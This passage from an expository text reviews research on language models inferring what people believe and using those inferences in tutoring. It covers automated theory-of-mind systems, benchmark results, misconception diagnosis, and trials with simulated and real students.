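LAIP's designers had to decide which mental states mattered. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision too. The system starts with as few mental states as possible and works out an answer. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another mental state, such as a goal or a belief, or looks further back in time.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to make a bouquet from them. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks they are fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses and what Kavya saw and believes, and it gives a 50% probability that she does. After AutoToM adds her goal and action, the answer is easier to infer, because someone who wanted a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged.

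Across five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 81%, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. A version with mental states chosen by hand got 83%, so choosing them automatically lowered the score by only about two percentage points.

AutoToM stops when its confidence is high. This sensibly saves computation, but the result can still be wrong because the true explanation may not be among its hypotheses. Zhang, Jin and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses and can misestimate likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. The second problem could affect the diagnosis of subtraction errors, because faulty ways of subtracting are often very similar.

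#### Making it fast enough

All this takes many calls to a language model. If a system made a separate call for each of 20 hypotheses at each of ten steps, a class of thirty would need 6,000 calls for one exercise. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, instead trained a model to produce several hypotheses and their probabilities in one go. Nobody had to tell it what people were really thinking. During training, it earned a reward for hypotheses that explained what people did:

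$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here $m_i$ is a hypothesis about someone's mind, $q_i$ is the probability the model gives it, and $a$ is what the person did. The first sum favours plausible hypotheses that fit the behaviour, and the second favours spreading the probability over several of them.

The two sums balance exactly at the answer given by Bayes' rule. For the child who wrote 50 − 23 = 33 and then 81 − 38 = 43, the weights were 36 for the copying rule and 2.5 for smaller-from-larger. The reward is 2.94 for an even split, 3.58 for complete confidence in copying, and 3.65 for the Bayesian answer of 94% to 6%, which is the highest possible with those two hypotheses. Adding a third hypothesis that also fits would raise the maximum, so the training rewards the model for proposing explanations it has missed.

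Zhang, Lu and colleagues report that small models trained this way were more accurate than the slower methods in grid and household tasks, and needed much less computation to run. In one example, a helper watches someone set a table. When the person picks up a second plate, the helper revises its guess about what the person needs and can start fetching things. The trained model also helped real people as they worked.

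*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) presents a design for a robot that builds things with a person. One language-model step predicts what the person would do under each possible goal, and a separate step compares those predictions with what the person did.

#### From diners to pupils

The people in these tests were diners, florists and people doing housework, but some of the same ideas are now reaching education. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) uses language models to find and describe misconceptions across whole courses and several years of students, which could replace much of the work of compiling catalogues by hand. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026), a language model reads a tutoring conversation and writes out what the student seems to believe, so that a teacher can read and dispute the hypothesis.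 It also cites evidence that adding a language model to knowledge tracing improves conversation-based estimates of what students know.

A tutor also needs to know what each misconception would lead a pupil to write. Liu and colleagues trained three small language models on ten algebra misconceptions at once. The models learned to reproduce all ten and could still solve equations correctly, but only when the training examples showed every step. They learned none of the misconceptions from final answers alone, however many examples they had. Five to 80 examples of each error, about as many as a classroom might supply, were also too few.

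Arithmetic allows a more reliable method, because a computer can run a faulty procedure exactly. A language model could propose a few hundred wrong ways to add and write each as a short program. The computer would then run them all on the boy's two sums, 2,975 + 1,828 and 27,493 + 1,509, and keep those that gave both his answers, 3,191 and 28,991. The right rule would only have to appear once, among any number of bad suggestions. Ross and Andreas mention work by Chandra and others that does something similar for programmers who misunderstand JavaScript. The method would be much harder to use on a pupil's ideas about the heart, since nobody can run those as a program.

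## Language models as teachers

LAIP and AutoToM use a language model to suggest explanations and a separate procedure to weigh them. Many language-model tutors have no such procedure. A developer writes instructions, such as "guide the student with questions and don't give away the answer", and the model generates the replies. If such a tutor infers what a pupil knows, the inference happens inside the model, where nobody can read off a prior or a posterior.

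Answering questions about a learner's mind is different from acting on the answers. A tutor might correctly report that a boy drops the units digit when he carries, and still assign him word problems instead of work on that mistake.

### Answering questions

Researchers have mostly tested language models with stories like the one about Sally's chocolate. Early successes were hard to interpret because trivial changes to a story could make a model fail. For example, if Sally's drawer had a glass front, Mary would see the chocolate when she came back, but a model that had only learned the usual pattern would still answer that she thinks it is in the hat.

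De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that newer reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer, handled changes to the stories and the wording better. The researchers wrote new altered stories, since the published ones might be in the models' training data. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and doubt that the models have acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

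A model's size also seems to matter. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and others of 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In that study, larger models were more sensitive to what a character in a story would know.

In these stories, the model is told what someone saw and has to infer what she believes. A teacher usually has to infer what a pupil believes from what he does, and models may be worse at that. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) cites a study by Worden and others in which leading models did poorly at modelling a student's state of mind and at judging which of two questions was harder.

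### Acting on the answers

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) told a model to make a character believe something, whereas the usual test describes how the character came to believe it. For example, to make Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she is in the lobby, the model can bring them both into the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava to the lobby. It can't tell Liam anything untrue.

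They gave 600 of these tasks to six models, and to 40 people who did 15 each. For every task, they also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arose and asked the models questions about it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
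| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Two older models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered at most 10% of questions correctly and almost never succeeded by acting. People did better than every model except GPT-5.

A question-only test would have ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first among these four models and GPT-5 last. GPT-5's answers also poorly predicted its actions. It succeeded on 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly and on 73% of the others.

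All the models did better when the goal was to give a character a true belief, which is what a teacher normally wants. But the models controlled where the characters went and what they saw, whereas a teacher has to find out what a pupil already believes.

Strategic games come closer to this, because a player has to infer the opponent's thinking from the opponent's moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model earned less. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent, and did better than people.

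The weaker models all did better when they were prompted to predict the employer's move and then play the best reply to that prediction. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, which matched people's. Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been. So prompting a model to think about the other player's mind can improve its play without making it a good judge of that mind. Groups that changed their moves more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini partly by making it repeat the same move less often.

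*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models that handle images as well as text and found that telling them to reason about other minds at a particular depth did not reliably change what they did. Most of the models failed to send coherent signals without words, and when there was a signal, the agents that were supposed to respond to it didn't.

### Choosing what to teach

To use the expected-gain rule, a teacher must predict how a learner would do with and without a lesson. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) describes an early demonstration in which one language model made this prediction about another. The teacher saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without an explanation. For each new question, it predicted the student's answer in both cases, then explained the questions where explaining seemed to help most.

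This way of choosing which questions to explain worked better than the others tested. It even let a weaker model teach a stronger one, which explaining random questions did not. Teachers also gave more useful explanations when they saw examples of explanations that had helped the same student. The teachers and students were all Flan-T5 and LLaMA models, which are very weak by today's standards.

In April 2026, Harootonian and colleagues tested twelve newer models on the graph task, in which a teacher sees the path a learner took and reveals one link the learner may not know. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic; Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google; and the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next 80B.

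Most of the twelve language models taught nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal teacher, and the Bayes-optimal model also best described most of their choices. Most also scored similarly to the better group of human teachers, who had seemed to consider the learner. Results were more mixed for a few, including o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. For nine of the twelve, the maps that people found hard tended to be hard for the model too.

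The prompts that had helped people did not reliably help the models. When asked to mark three links the learner might not know, the models mostly marked sensible ones, but they didn't teach better afterwards, and some taught worse. Asking them to mark links to the most valuable circles did more harm.

One explanation is that most of the models had little room to improve. Harootonian and colleagues suggest another, which is that people skip the inference to save effort unless a prompt makes them do it, whereas a language model may have no similar reason to skip it. The prompts may also have caused some confusion, because both kinds, as printed in the paper, include a worked example in which the learner uses a link that isn't on the map.

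#### What a good fit leaves open

As with people, a good fit shows only that the models chose as if they had inferred what the learner knew. In the earlier small map, the learner went to A and then C, and the best link to reveal was the one from A to D. A teacher could pick the same link by following the rule "replace her last step with a better one", without working out which links she knows. That rule would fail on other maps, but a language model could have learned hundreds of similar rules, or one complicated rule that nobody could put into words.

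Harootonian and colleagues suggest testing models on maps where shortcuts fail and on learners who behave unusually. For example, researchers could tell the teacher that this learner chose at random among the complete paths she knew, but will plan properly next time. Her not going from A to D would then be much weaker evidence that she doesn't know that link. Revealing it would gain her about 1.1 points on average, while revealing either link on the route through B would gain her about 1.2. A teacher who reasons about her knowledge should therefore switch to one of the links through B, while a teacher who follows the last-step rule will still reveal A to D.

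*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), discusses evidence that language models represent characters' beliefs internally and that these representations affect the models' behaviour. Researchers could look for a representation of the learner's missing links during the graph task, then alter it to see whether the model teaches a different link. This would be a more direct test than fitting the model's choices.

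### When a wrong diagnosis does no harm

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) tested something closer to ordinary tutoring than the graph task, which gives a teacher one decision and a clear map. A model has to notice an error in algebra, identify the misconception behind it and correct it in conversation. The study used five small open-weight models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

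In a test of diagnosis, each model matched 220 wrong answers to a list of 55 misconceptions. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, picked the right misconception 54.5% of the time. That is far better than guessing, which would get about 2%, but as a tutor it would still start with the wrong diagnosis nearly half the time. It did much better on factual errors (83%) than on conceptual ones (46%). Because the list supplied the misconceptions, the models also didn't have to generate them, which is the step where the boy's teacher got stuck.

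Noticing an error turned out to be a different skill from explaining it. On a set of right and wrong answers, Mistral-7B was the best of the five models at telling them apart, but it was the worst at diagnosing errors. Seeing more of the conversation made all five models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they became more inclined to call any answer wrong. Human tutors tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that the pupil has understood.

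In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, each tutor worked through 106 cases with a simulated student, who then tried a new problem. The researchers sometimes told the tutor the student's actual misconception, sometimes a different misconception of the same general type, and sometimes nothing.

| What the tutor was told | Students who then showed understanding |
|---|---|
| The right misconception | 76.6% |
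| A wrong misconception | 80.8% |
| Nothing | 78.5% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of about five percentage points, but it would probably have detected a much larger one.

The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or they may have used it without making any difference to the student. The second could happen if a general explanation was good enough, just as a good enough lesson on borrowing would make it pointless to find out which faulty procedure a child has. Comparing the tutors' first messages would help to tell these apart, because a tutor that opens in the same way whatever diagnosis it is given isn't using the information.

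#### What counts as success

The success rate depends heavily on the scoring method. In a separate experiment with the same five tutors, Lee and colleagues scored 2,250 conversations in two main ways. The success rate was 42.1% when they checked the student's solution to the new problem for the exact correct answer, and 81.3% when a language model judged whether the student showed understanding.

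The judge's instructions allowed for slips in arithmetic. A student who explains carrying correctly but adds 8 and 5 to get 12 would fail the exact-answer check but could pass under the judge. In 949 conversations, the student failed the exact-answer check but passed under the judge. In 222 of these, the student had the right number but wrote it differently. In the other 727, the judge gave credit for something else, such as sound reasoning.

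Human raters mostly agreed with the judge. On 100 conversations selected for their quality, they passed 88% of the students, compared with 89% for the judge and 52% for exact matching. This supports using the judge to measure understanding, although the raters agreed only moderately with one another. A teacher would want both the judge's score and the exact-match score, because a pupil who can explain the method but rarely gets the answer needs different help from one who doesn't understand the method.

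#### Students who already know the answer

A language model, GPT-5-mini, played all the students. Its instructions described the misconception it should show and said that it could gradually come to understand if the tutor was effective. Without tutoring it solved only 6.6% of the problems, so it did keep to its role. But unlike a child who has used a faulty rule for a year, the model already knew the correct method, and it may have taken almost any competent explanation as a cue to start using it.

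*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) cites comparisons in which simulated students differed from real ones in their errors and in how they learned. It also cites teachers who found the simulated students unrealistically attentive. Still, one clear advantage of simulated students is that researchers can give a tutor wrong diagnoses of what the students know without harming anyone.

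### Why the findings differ

The instructions in the graph task make it much easier to infer what the learner knows. They list every link and every reward, state the goal, and include the key assumption of inverse planning, that the learner took the best path available to her. The learner also has gaps in her knowledge but no false beliefs. A tutor in conversation, by contrast, has to work out what the pupil is trying to do, what he believes, and how far his words reflect his beliefs.

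The models also differed. Lee and colleagues' five main tutors were all small, while the graph task included much stronger models, such as GPT-5. Lee and colleagues repeated the scoring experiment with two stronger tutors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and found much the same gap between the two methods. But they didn't repeat the test with wrong diagnoses, so a larger model might have used the wrong diagnoses and taught worse as a result. More capable models aren't always consistent, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models whose scores in the graph task varied most from run to run.

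The two studies also measured different things. Harootonian and colleagues scored the teacher's choice against the best one available, so the score did not depend on whether a learner learned anything. Lee and colleagues scored what the student did afterwards, which depends on the student as well as the tutor. A student who recovered after a tutor's carefully chosen words might have recovered without them.

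Researchers could remove much of this uncertainty by running the graph task again and sometimes telling the teacher, falsely, that the learner already knows the link from A to D. A model that uses information about the learner should then reveal a different link and score lower. If the strongest models passed this test and still taught equally well after a wrong diagnosis in conversation, the students or the lessons would probably explain why the wrong diagnosis did no harm.

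### How often tutors use what they infer

Few studies of language-model tutors have looked at the whole chain from inference to learning. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies, published mainly between 2022 and August 2026:

| What the study included | Studies out of 88 |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching strategy | 62 |
| A model of the learner's state | 20 |
| Teaching that depended on that model | 14 |
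| Both of these, a teaching strategy and a measured outcome | 9 |
| A measure of learning in real people | 10 |
| A test of later memory or of transfer to new material | 1 |

Most of the studies didn't include a model of the learner, but tutors that had one usually used it. The low figures near the bottom partly reflect the studies' aims, since researchers building a better way to simulate students have no reason to run a classroom trial. Including a component also doesn't show that it works, because a tutor can keep a detailed but inaccurate record of a pupil.

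### Trials with real students

The largest trial with recent models had encouraging results on how well they teach. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took two practice tests for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Between the tests, each person spent an hour being tutored by an AI or a human, or watching unrelated videos. The 13 AI tutors included GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and several Claude Opus models. The trial took place in summer 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

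Students with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra questions out of 27. Their gains were equivalent to those of students with expert human tutors, to within about four points. The researchers could establish this equivalence for the two halves of the exam combined and for the mathematical half, but not for the verbal half alone.

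The trial doesn't show how much the tutors' understanding of their students contributed, because every tutor, human or AI, received a list of the questions the student had got wrong. One of the cheapest models, Gemma 4 31B, produced gains equivalent to a human tutor's for about seven cents a session. That would be surprising if the benefit came mainly from subtle diagnosis, but the trial tested many tutors separately, so one such result could be luck. In the mathematics half of the trial, faster replies from tutors went with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with more learning.

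*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested the value of diagnosis more directly. In its experiment, 400 adults learned to write equations for fencing problems. One problem asked for the equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, which is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a standard explanation, and a third got the standard explanation plus a few sentences by Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own error. A fourth group talked with the same model, which withheld the answer and guided them towards it with questions.

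Explaining people's own errors to them worked no better than the standard explanation, and neither was reliably better than just showing the correct equation. This agrees with the result from simulated students, but the task may be part of the reason. Someone who wrote 2x + 2y = 500 can see from the correct equation that they left out the gate. But the boy with the carrying rule might not be able to tell from the correct answer, 4,803, what he had done to get 3,191.

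The conversations helped, though Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. People resolved 64% of their errors in them. On test questions similar to the practice, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who got explanations. A tutor who asks questions gets new evidence with every reply, so better diagnosis may have played a part. But the conversations also took nearly twice as long and gave people more practice, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

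Some evidence suggests that keeping track of a learner helps over a longer period. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial, run by Chung and others, of a system that combined a language-model tutor with a program that chose the difficulty of the next exercise based on how the student was doing. Students who used this system did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who got the exercises in a fixed order. Such a system needs a good estimate of how much a student can do, but it doesn't need to identify the student's mistaken beliefs.

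Other trials have found less benefit. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 148 university students, those who got earlier access to an AI tutor did better on homework but not in exams. Asher and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints learned no more than students with a textbook and notes.

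In a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.32 for human tutoring in an analysis of 36 studies. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. About one student message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested reply.

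No tutor could infer much about a misconception from that. The tutor in the fencing experiment had an easier job because it stepped in after every error, so it always had at least one wrong equation to work from.
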